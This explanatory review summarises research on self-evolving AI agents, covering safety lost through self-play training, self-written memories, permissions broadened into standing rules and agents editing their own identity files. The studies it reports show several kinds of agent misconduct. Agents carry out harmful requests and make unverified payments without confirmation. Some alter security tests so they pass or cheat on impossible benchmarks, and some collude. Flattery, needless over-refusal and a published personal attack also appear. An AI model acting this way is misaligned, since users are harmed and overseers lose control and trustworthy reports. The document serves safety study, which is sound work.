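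In one task, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused. After self-training, it opened the editing software and started work. SEAgent had become much better at using software, which could explain some of the rise in completed unsafe actions but not the loss of a refusal. A separate measure of the agent's intent to act unsafely also rose in most categories.

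Shao's team partly restored the safety of the smallest Absolute Zero model with a round of DPO on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. The model's HarmBench score had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, and the repair raised it to 62.75%. The pairs came from an outside dataset, so the repair also made the loop less self-directed.

### Are self-chosen tasks to blame?

Shao's team inspected the puzzles and found ordinary programming tasks with nothing harmful in them. But earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, even when people choose every example. Comparing the model before and after training therefore can't show that letting it set the tasks caused the damage.

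*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest contrast. It tested models that had learned mathematics or coding from human-set tasks, through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The models' reasoning improved, and they stayed as safe as before or became safer on five collections containing 1,418 harmful prompts in total.

Cho and colleagues also explain why this can happen. They use the same reweighting formula as the analysis of sharpening, with β again the strength of the penalty, but the reward is now g, the success rate of a way of answering a prompt. Training therefore favours each way of answering in proportion to w = e^(g/β). If s is the chance that it is safe, the change in average safety satisfies

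|change in safety| ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E(w)

This is the selection term of Price's equation again. If safe ways of answering are exactly as successful as unsafe ones, the covariance between safety and success is zero and safety doesn't change. But the proof assumes that training finds the ideal solution for each prompt. It doesn't cover cases where learning to solve a puzzle changes shared weights and so alters the answer to an unrelated harmful request. This is the most likely cause of the damage in Shao's experiment.

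Both studies used Qwen2.5 models and automatically checked answers, and a decline came with the self-chosen tasks but not the human-chosen ones. That result could easily come from one of the other differences between the studies. They used different safety tests and different judges, and Cho's team stopped its own training runs early, which may have limited any drift.

A fairer test would train two copies of one model with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, one on its own puzzles and the other on puzzles written by people, and then give both the same safety tests. A rougher version could use existing models. Zhao's team compared Absolute Zero's skill with that of SimpleRL-Zoo, which started from the same seven-billion-parameter base model but trained on mathematics problems chosen by people, and Cho's team tested SimpleRL-Zoo for safety. Running Shao's tests on both models would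 at least remove the differences in measurement.

Shao and colleagues ran one experiment that held the tasks fixed and changed the training method. They took the puzzles that the smaller coding model had solved during self-play, along with its solutions, and used them for ordinary fine-tuning of the original model. HarmBench safety fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. This is a single comparison on one model, but it suggests that how a model learns from its tasks can matter a great deal, whoever chose them.

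### Why a model's own answers cause less forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) helps explain that difference. It compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and model families. Reinforcement learning achieved strong performance on the new task with much less forgetting of old abilities, mainly because it uses on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the current version of the model. Other features of the algorithm mattered less. Collecting fresh answers only at the start of each pass through the data may capture much of the benefit.

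*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It finds that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For new probabilities π and old probabilities π₀, one form of this is

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers y. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 30% of the time, correctly in a textbook's style 0.1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Training on its own correct answers until it always gives them moves it by log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Training on the textbook's answers moves it by log(1/0.001), or about 6.9. Both models now answer correctly, but one has moved much further from where it started.

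Reinforcement learning differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that it trains on the model's own outputs (on-policy data) and learns from wrong answers. *RL's Razor* tested which of these explains the difference in results by varying them separately on science questions. The on-policy data made the difference, with or without wrong answers.

This fits Shao's result reasonably well. The fine-tuned model learned from a fixed record of answers that successive versions had written during self-play, while the reinforcement learner always learned from newly written answers. Shao and colleagues point instead to pressure from the training objective, and their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

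Self-directed training has an advantage over training on outside text because it tends to change less of what the model already does, including its bad tendencies as well as its good ones. But the model that learned from its own fresh answers still lost seven points of safety, and a model that forgets less on average may still lose its refusals.

### Learning from easy successes

A lopsided mix of tasks can change an agent's behavior even when its weights stay fixed. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Alignment Tipping Process* with agents that see a record of their past choices and rewards at the start of each new task. The researchers set the tasks, so the experiments did not test agents that choose their own curriculum.

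In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly, which cost 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, which cost 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 units on a simple problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The researchers had trained two versions of a small Qwen model to use the tool when appropriate, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In each round, the agents worked through simple problems and then faced hard ones. The number of simple problems rose to five in the fifth round.

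| Model | Tool use on hard problems | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The two versions with extra training started ahead of the original Qwen model and finished behind it. Han and colleagues describe the agents as drifting towards self-interest, but the agents seem instead to have learned a rule for using the tool that was sound on simple problems and applied it to hard ones. On a simple problem, the tool is worth its extra charge only if it raises the chance of a right answer by about 42 percentage points, while on a hard problem 10 points is enough. If each problem incurs one charge, the GRPO version's average reward on hard problems fell from about 2.5 units to 2.0, so it did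 worse even at serving its supposed self-interest.

In another experiment, which rewarded misconduct directly, the outcome depended on whether early attempts succeeded. Eight agents chose whether to collude, after training that discouraged it. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. When success needed only two or four colluders, early successes encouraged the others and collusion rose over three rounds, weakening the trained behaviour. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to nearly zero, so the same learning process reinforced the trained behaviour.

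Training also held up better in some settings than the study's general warning implies. In a bargaining game, Han's team told some agents to push a number up and others to push it down, and counted a violation whenever an agent failed to push in its assigned direction. Over six rounds, violations rose in the original Qwen model and in GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed low in the Qwen version trained for its role with DPO.

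## How does self-curated memory change an agent's conduct?

Han and colleagues' experiments showed that a record of past choices can change an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. Many agents now write their own memories, deciding which experiences to keep, how to word them and which to turn into rules. In most experiments so far, memories of ordinary, harmless work made agents more likely to act and less likely to refuse, check or ask. Memories of refusing have the opposite effect, but they also make agents turn down reasonable requests.

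### From an event to a rule

Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, sort memory systems by how far they process what happened. The simplest keep a full record of each task. Others add criticism and corrections, and the most ambitious compress many records into general rules. An agent that manages its own memory may do all of this in one cycle:

1. The agent acts on a request and receives feedback.
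2. It reflects on what went well or badly.
3. It writes down a lesson.
4. It summarises the lesson together with older ones.
5. It promotes some lessons to standing instructions or reusable skills.
6. On a later task, it retrieves whatever seems relevant and acts again.

Das and colleagues write the middle of this cycle as two operations:

Dₖ ← reflect(Aₖ | Hₖ, C, M, T)

Aₖ₊₁ ← promote(Aₖ | Dₖ, L)

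Here Aₖ is the agent after k updates, and Hₖ is the history of what it saw and did. C, M and T are the agent's instruction files, memory and tools, Dₖ is the log of lessons, and L is the language model that uses that log to rewrite the agent's files. A lesson that reaches the instruction files has the widest effect, because the model reads those files on every task.

Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations and tested it on ten queries after every tenth conversation. Its conduct was stable until conversation 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that between conversations 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was one run of one model, so it shows that a single memory entry can make an agent less safe,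 but not how often this happens.

That agent retrieved past cases but did not write policies. In an agent that runs the full cycle, one refund could affect a wider range of later cases. Suppose the first record reads "parcel two weeks late, refunded the postage, customer gave five stars". The lesson might be "refunding postage on a late parcel worked well", the summary "refunds resolve delivery complaints", and the standing instruction "offer a refund when a customer is unhappy". Each version is a fair shortening of the one before, but the last covers customers who never asked for money. Following the instruction also adds evidence that seems to support it. The agent offers more refunds, gets more high ratings and stores more successes, but its memory gains no examples of customers satisfied by an apology alone.

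### How past success weakens refusals

Shao's team found a larger effect in SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, which practised on office software. SE-Agent ran on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights and spent three rounds fixing faults in real software, drawing strategies from its own attempts. The researchers then gave it RedCode-Gen's requests for malicious code, with and without showing it those strategies.

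| Condition | Refused | Completed the harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With its own strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With its strategies and a reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

When the agent could see the strategies, it neither refused nor completed the remaining quarter of the requests. A reminder that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide for itself restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals.

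The comparison leaves open whether the strategies caused the damage or whether any long text would have. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Absolute Zero, tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then faced harmful requests. Across seven models and three safety tests, harmful actions increased in all 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a test for web agents, the share of harmful requests that the agents carried out rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

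The researchers then replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of BrowserART's harmful requests with no memories, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. The other four models tested this way also stayed much closer to their original rates on BrowserART with the extra instructions than with memories. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Retrieving more memories at once increased the effect, even though each memory was harmless.

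Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to do a task, such as opening a container and placing an object in it, and contained nothing about when to stop. In other cases, the memories had only helped the agent format its output, which let it complete a task it would otherwise have failed. Such cases made up at most 17% of the total on BrowserART but between 18% and 39% in the household test. Part of the apparent loss of safety in the household test was therefore a gain in competence, as may also be true for SEAgent.

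The household agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its starting level of safety. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to fall. Yet the memories came from tasks in which going ahead was right. An agent that learns only from such tasks has no chance to learn when its methods stop being appropriate.

### When success conflicts with the user's interest

An agent can also repeat actions that were previously rated highly, even against the user's interests. Shao and colleagues tested seven models on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of actions and their ratings, then a new query for which the highly rated action would be wrong. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

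The models never chose the unsafe action without memories, but with them they chose it in 71.8% of cases on average. A reminder to treat memories as references reduced this to 51.4%. GPT-5 did best and Gemini 2.5 Pro worst, so general ability did not guarantee good judgement about when to disregard a habit that had worked before.

The researchers wrote the memories themselves in this main version of the experiment, so it measures how readily models follow a misleading record but gives little evidence of how often an agent would create one. The customer-service run of 100 conversations is better evidence of how often that happens, because the agent's own interactions produced the harmful entry, but it is much smaller.

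### How a lesson loses its conditions

A useful lesson usually applies only under certain conditions. "Delete without asking" may be sensible for scratch files on one person's computer but disastrous for a company's records. Each time a model summarises the lesson, it may drop a condition to save space. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of preserving a given condition, the chance that the condition survives ten rewrites is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the system has deleted the original record, later rewrites have no source from which to restore a lost condition.

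In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) use "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through summarising and "procedural drift" for the reinforcement of poor ways of working. They propose a separate layer that checks changes for consistency before they enter memory, but do not test it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how much skill a model can lose by updating its own memory. They chose 19 grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory, then had it build one from those puzzles and their correct solutions. When the model updated its memory after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same 19 fell from 100% to 52.6% in ten rounds. Accuracy stayed at 100% when it summarised all 19 in a single update. Both methods used the same puzzles and solutions, so the repeated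 piecemeal rewriting must have caused the loss.

In another experiment, the researchers changed what the agent could do during an update. The table shows its accuracy after 400 steps.

| What the agent did with its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons without rewriting them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
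| Kept the raw records | 76.6% |

The agent damaged old lessons by rewriting them, and it also copied their mistakes into new ones. Even the agent that never revisited its old lessons did worse than the one with raw records, because its first summary had already lost information. Zhang and colleagues found that summaries sometimes merged unrelated kinds of task and sometimes removed the conditions under which a method worked.

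When four stronger, recent models had full control of their memories, each improved at first but then also declined. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, while GPT-5.5 rose from 78% to 80% and then fell to 68%. These scores measure puzzle-solving, not conduct. But a limit on a permission is also a condition, and a model that drops conditions from puzzle methods could easily drop that too.

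### One-off permissions

A single note can be enough to change how an agent handles permissions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, it faced a task with much higher stakes, where a careful agent would check with the user first.

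The researchers distinguish three sets of situations: those in which the user's instruction applies, sc(H), those that the note covers, sc(m), and those in which the agent acts on the note, sc_π(m). A note is too broad if it covers situations in which the instruction doesn't apply. Even with an accurate note, the agent can go wrong by acting on it in situations it doesn't cover. A full transcript of the original conversation has exactly the same scope as the instruction, so any harm it causes must arise when the agent reads it.

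Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction. One included the words "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With that note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent about $1.2 million in supplier payments to an unverified account in all ten attempts, whereas without it the model questioned the account every time.

The next table gives the rate of unsafe actions across 100 everyday tasks, such as managing appointments or benefits. All the notes came from coding tasks.

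| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For most of these models, writing the note did more damage than remembering the conversation. Narrower wording would not solve the problem, because notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time in one comparison, against 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6's notes still affected later tasks in most settings, even though only 15% of them stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models.

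A user's remark about one task could also become a lasting goal. When the user said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the request to that task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then skipped checks on unrelated work in more than half of its attempts. This is close to a change of values, since the agent gives speed more weight than its designers or user asked for.

In a third set of experiments, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating out-of-date software tests. They then met a correct test that had caught a real security fault. With its own notes on the earlier sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 changed this test in 82.3% of attempts so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 0.8% with transcripts of the same sessions and 3.2% with no memory, so nearly all the harm came from the model's summary of its experience rather than the experience itself.

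More capable models were less affected by their notes in some of these tests but not in others. On ImpossibleBench, whose tests can be passed only by breaking the specification, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by only four percentage points for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and from 18% to 19% for Fable 5, the strongest model in the study. Liang and colleagues designed all the later tasks to fall outside the scope of the notes, so these rates don't estimate how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

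### Preferences that spill into unrelated work

Requests for kindness had a similar effect. After users described a loss and asked for gentle company, all five Claude models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer a user's weaker poem to a better one. Sonnet 4.6 missed errors in 29.3% of users' incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%.

Other users complained that past feedback had been too soft and had let their mistakes through. The resulting notes made the models harsh. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, compared with about 1% before. A memory meant to make an agent more honest can therefore overcorrect a trait such as flattery and cause errors in the opposite direction.

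Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied a less visible effect. When an agent uses a software tool, it fills in settings that the user may never see. The researchers built 105 scenarios in which memories of the user's private life might influence the settings the agent chose for a work task. In one, the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue.

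The researchers listed the settings that mattered in each scenario, P*, and counted those that moved to a worse value, D. The degradation rate is

r = |D| / |P*|

If a scenario has four critical settings and the memories change three of them for the worse, r is 0.75. Across eight models, average r ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 when the memories expressed a relevant leaning, such as impatience or a taste for risk, and from 0.05 to 0.12 when they were neutral but similar in length and detail.

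A language model had seen the task when it wrote the memories, so the effect might have come from words the two shared. To test this, the researchers gave each scenario memories that were written for a different scenario and shared no vocabulary with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. In a Llama model, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction such as to be quick or thrifty. Reversing that shift restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. The model seems to have processed a fact about someone's private life much as it would an instruction.

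In the main version, the researchers gave the memories directly to the model. They also tested three popular memory systems that selected what to save from simulated conversations, and the drift persisted. These systems often removed the personal context and stored the preference as a general instruction. A preference for cheap flights could then reach the model as a preference for anything cheap.

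An automated scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 with settings that an agent's memories might sway. Dabas and colleagues built stress tests for 50 of the flagged tools and 50 of the others, and induced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one test, the agent made a private repository of healthcare code public. But the researchers had refined their scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case measure of susceptibility and do not estimate how common the problem is.

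### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Das and colleagues' SEABench benchmark is one of the fullest tests of the whole memory cycle. It places an agent in a fictional person's digital life, with 89 linked files covering areas such as email, health, money and travel. In each of its 48 task sequences, the agent may edit either its standing instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills, but not more than one of these. The sequences combine these three options with four areas of life and four kinds of harm: breaching privacy, carrying information or permissions into the wrong setting, inventing facts, and weakening safeguards.

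In the first part of a sequence, the agent works on ordinary tasks, learns how well it did and may update itself. The researchers then switch off updating and test the agent's safety on tasks that all have a safe solution. A paired agent that never updated itself takes the same tests.

Self-updating made the agents more useful. They completed 47.2% of the 720 test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanged partners. Completion rose by 2.5 to 33.8 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and editable material. The exception was Kimi K2.5, which wrote tools that suited only the tasks it had practised on.

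The updated agents failed the safety criteria in 43.9% of the tests.

| Safety failures in updated agents | Rate |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 30.0% |
| Edits to tools and skills | 55.8% |
| Edits to standing instructions | 38.8% |
| Edits to memory procedures | 37.1% |

Mistakes were riskiest in skills, since the agent could run a skill again without thinking the task through. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. In the instruction files, a new rule containing a word such as "always" often overrode a safety statement at the top. Memory procedures tended to lose the context in which information applied.

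The paired agents had no safety failures, but that comparison exaggerates the difference because of how SEABench chooses its tests. A model proposes tasks and rewrites them up to five times to find a test that the updated agent fails and its partner passes. The partners' lack of failures is therefore largely a result of that search, and the 43.9% does not indicate how often failures occur in everyday use.

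The researchers also counted failures on every version of a task that the search tried. Updated agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%, and unchanged agents in 833, or 24%. This is a fairer estimate of the effect on these tasks, although the search still favoured versions on which the updated agent failed. Most of the failures in this wider set would have happened without self-updating. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own.

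The agents' written reasoning gave some warning. In a sample of Kimi's reasoning, the agent left 27.8% of identified risks unresolved before updating and 46.6% afterward. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from edited instructions or memory procedures, but only 55% of those from edited skills. An agent can reason sensibly and still cause harm by using a faulty tool. This kind of monitoring also needs access to the reasoning, which Grok's developer encrypts.

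### Memories that carry caution forward

Memory can also preserve good conduct. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 50 harmful tasks alongside the harmless ones, and controlled whether the resulting memories showed refusals, completions or both. Memories of completing harmful tasks made GPT-4o steadily less safe, but memories of refusing them largely prevented this decline, even when both kinds were present.

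But the agent also succeeded markedly less often on harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too much. A lesson about refusing can lose the conditions that limited it, just as a lesson about going ahead can. If "I declined to bypass this building's alarm" becomes "decline requests about alarms", the agent won't help someone whose own alarm is faulty.

Later experience can also correct a mistaken lesson. *Use and Disuse* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated house that failed to find an apple and a potato before it ran out of moves. After finding such objects in later episodes, the agent revised its account and attributed the earlier failures to the number of moves that searching takes. It could make this correction because it kept getting new evidence from the house. But an agent that has stopped asking for confirmation may never learn which of its actions the user would have vetoed.

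Several designs try to keep such lessons from being applied too broadly. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes testing a lesson on other cases, including some near the edge of where it should apply, before the agent keeps it. A lesson that helps with similar tasks may do harm on slightly different ones. Narrowing the scope of harmful lessons after the fact repaired some of them while preserving what was useful.

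*LiSA* (2026) applies a similar caution to a guard, a separate model that decides whether to block a request. The guard keeps narrower rules where similar requests have had different correct answers, and it reuses a broad rule only when a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability is high enough. For example, if a rule has been right three times out of three and there is no prior information about it, one can be 95% sure only that its true reliability is above about 47%. After 30 successes out of 30, that lower limit rises to about 91%.

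The guard in *Membrane* (2026) learns both from letting harmful requests through and from blocking harmless ones. After each verdict, a model may create a memory, refine an existing one, or delete one that misled the guard. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) restricts what an agent may learn from a blocked action. The agent may record another way to do the job if a tool timed out, but not a way around a safeguard that stopped the action. When a lesson could be both useful and risky, the instructions favour a version that applies only under narrow conditions.

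These guards have information that most agents lack. Membrane's verdicts indicate whether it was right to block the request, whereas a customer service agent usually learns only whether the customer was pleased.

### Which remedies address which fault

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) separates two questions that a single failure rate combines: how often does the agent retrieve a memory that could mislead it, and how often does it then act on that memory? The overall rate is the product:

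rate of violations = chance of retrieving a risky memory × chance of acting on it

If an agent retrieves a risky memory on 40% of tasks and acts on it in half of those tasks, memory causes a violation on 20% of tasks. In the experiments on one-off permissions, every session began with the memory loaded, so the retrieval rate was always 100%. An agent that searches a large store may find a given risky note less often, but a larger store may also contain more such notes.

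Relevance filters target the first factor. In Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, a filter removed every biased memory, because the private memories had nothing to do with the professional tasks. On 50 harder cases, where recognizing relevance took some reasoning, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. For instance, if the task is to plan a meal, a filter might discard the fact that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, even though it implies that the user is probably vegetarian.

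Reminders, which are meant to address the second factor, helped in every experiment that reported their effect, but were never sufficient. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still above the 0.07 measured with neutral memories. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents with misleading memories and biased feedback in *MemEvoBench* and likewise found that fixed instructions were an insufficient defence.

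Keeping the original records preserves the conditions that summaries lose. Agents that Zhang and colleagues allowed to choose mostly kept raw records and summarised little, and they did better than agents forced to summarise at every step. But raw records take up more and more space, and agents can still draw the wrong lesson from them. On tasks that involved working through a batch of decisions already marked as reviewed, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time, whether it had transcripts or its own notes. Liang and colleagues suggest storing each permission with the task and person it came from, and asking the user before relying on an old preference to take an irreversible action. They have not tested either proposal.

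### What the agent remembers

An agent needs some rule for what to forget, and a natural one is to keep the memories that prove useful. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such rules put safety-critical memories at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, refuses ten harmful ones and stores each task it completes. Its memory will contain up to 990 examples of complying and none of refusing.

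Forgetting by age can have the same effect. One method that Lam and colleagues adopt gives each memory a weight

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved it, and η and κ set how quickly and in what pattern the weight falls. With κ = 1 and η = 30 days, a memory that the agent used yesterday has a weight of 0.97, and one that it last used 90 days ago has a weight of 0.05. A warning about a rare kind of fraud would fade because it had not been needed, while the refund habit stayed fresh. A designer could exempt such warnings from decay, but would have to identify them first.

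These systems therefore mostly keep memories of what completed a task or pleased the person who asked. The agent's values have some influence, which the experiments show more clearly in how the agent uses its memories than in what it stores. Claude Fable 5 wrote standing rules in at least 69% of its notes about permissions, much like the weaker models, but acted unsafely on only about 5% of the later tasks. None of these experiments made an agent choose between a memory that supported its trained values and one that would bring more success, so they do not show which it would keep.

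## What happens when an agent can rewrite its own stated values?

Some agents can edit the file that describes their own character, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md. Such an agent can change its stated values in a single step, without first accumulating ordinary memories. In the few experiments so far, unusual statements mostly became less distinctive or less forceful, and what an agent wrote and how it behaved often changed separately.

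### OpenClaw's SOUL.md

OpenClaw's template for SOUL.md has sections on core truths, boundaries, tone and continuity. Under it, the agent should have opinions, check before taking public actions that nobody requested, and behave like a guest in its user's life. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent also has an operating manual, AGENTS.md, and a file of selected memories, MEMORY.md. All three files are plain text, and the agent can edit any of them.

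Because the agent reads SOUL.md in every normal session, the file also influences how the agent revises it. Suppose the file describes bluntness as a good trait and a user complains about a rude reply. The agent could conclude that it should be gentler or that the user was too sensitive, and the existing text makes the second conclusion more likely.

How much such a file matters seems to depend on the instructions it contains. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Five agents that differed only in SOUL.md averaged between 9 and 261 words per post or comment, while five that differed only in the underlying model averaged between 92 and 216. But the prompt that started each session of the SOUL.md experiment included a reminder to follow the SOUL.md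 personality, which probably increased the file's influence. Length and tone are also easier to change than values.

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left coding agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. A file called SOUL.md described the agent as curious and easily bored. Removing this file and part of the other instructions made no clear difference to the range of things the agents did. Such a description may add little if the model would behave that way anyway.

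### A file with an uncertain author

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the code, and a long personal attack on him then appeared on the agent's blog. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the agent's SOUL.md, which included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Neither line is in OpenClaw's template. The agent's anonymous operator claimed not to know when those lines had appeared or changed.

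Wilson and colleagues cite this as a documented case of personality drift, and for that reason they did not let their own agents edit SOUL.md. Shambaugh, who is less certain, puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack on its own, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. Even if the agent acted alone, the operator may have written the combative lines. Some of the file has spelling mistakes that look human and some reads like AI writing, so Shambaugh suspects that a person and an AI both contributed. There is no public record of the edits to settle the question.

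Developers of other systems have noticed the same gap. *SemaClaw* (2026) gives the example of an agent still named "code-reviewer" after edits to its SOUL.md have turned it into a general assistant. Other agents would keep sending it code to review, and the system has no way to detect the change.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can edit its profile, but its constitution is among the files it cannot change through ordinary edits. Messages from the public cannot trigger an edit to its identity. One such agent, Hope, had been running for 161 days by August 2026 while modifying its own code. The published evidence covers its repairs, costs and test scores, but not whether its values stayed the same.

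### What agents changed when they had the chance

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated desert to record the edits agents make to their own identities. In each run, 25 agents, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, compete for too little water. Each has a permanent profile that lists its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and an editable copy that starts out identical. The characters range from Mire, who starts with no moral boundaries, to a medic who won't refuse aid to the dying.

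An agent can edit its copy only during reflection. It scores each new memory from 1 to 10 for importance, and reflection begins when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 40, five memories that each score 8 are enough. The agent then sees both profiles and some of its most important memories, and decides whether it has changed. According to the instructions, the expected outcome is no change.

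Most agents did not revise their profiles. In runs of 40 turns, five of the 25 agents made a revision when the threshold was 40, two did when it was 80, and one did when it was 150. The seven ruthless characters gained a net two boundaries that protected other people at each of the thresholds of 40 and 80, but none at 150. The four most helpful characters showed no net change at any threshold.

Four added boundaries are very little evidence, and such counts can easily mislead. In one run of a larger pilot, the ruthless characters gained nine boundaries overall, but after the researchers merged close paraphrases and classified the rest, the net gain in boundaries protecting others was only one. Across the pilot's nine runs of up to 300 turns, agents added 111 boundaries. The most common subject was self-deception, which accounted for 27 of them. For example, an exiled negotiator wrote, "I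 will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

Ng's team offer several explanations for the kinder revisions. Haiku's training to be helpful and harmless may make it resist a ruthless role. Showing an agent its old and new selves side by side may prompt it to write a story about moral growth, and the desert survival story may itself prompt moral language. The researchers have not yet run agents without an assigned character, which would show what Haiku writes when it has no role to resist.

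Death also affects which revisions they could observe, so an average over revised profiles leaves out the characters who died early. Hale, a water profiteer, died before reflecting in six of nine pilot runs. In another, he survived long enough to revise his profile five times and eventually described himself as "capable of self-deception".

The simulation does not enforce the boundaries that agents write, so an agent can promise not to prey on others and then attack a neighbour for water. The researchers recorded the agents' actions but have not yet tested whether a new boundary predicts later conduct, so their results are about what agents write about themselves.

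### Restoring the file without restoring the behaviour

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's self-description, so the experiment tests the effects of the rewrite and not an agent's choice to make it. The original text called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and the replacement called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. While the replacement was in place, the agent, which used GPT-4.1 mini, talked with users who repeatedly preferred speed and confidence, and it decided which of these interactions to store in memory. Tallam then restored the original text but kept the memories.

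The test consisted of five decisions with incomplete information, such as how to handle a suspicious payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly each answer showed the decisive style.

| | No memories | Memories from the decisive period |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Decisive text | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Tallam calculates the share of the change that survived as

H = (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

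The decisive text produced the full shift towards decisiveness immediately, without any memories. After the original file was restored, about two-thirds of the shift remained because of the agent's memories.

The experiment did not include an agent that kept the original text throughout and met the same impatient users. If such an agent had also scored about 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect of its own, and the result would show only that an agent with a memory adapts to users who like quick answers.

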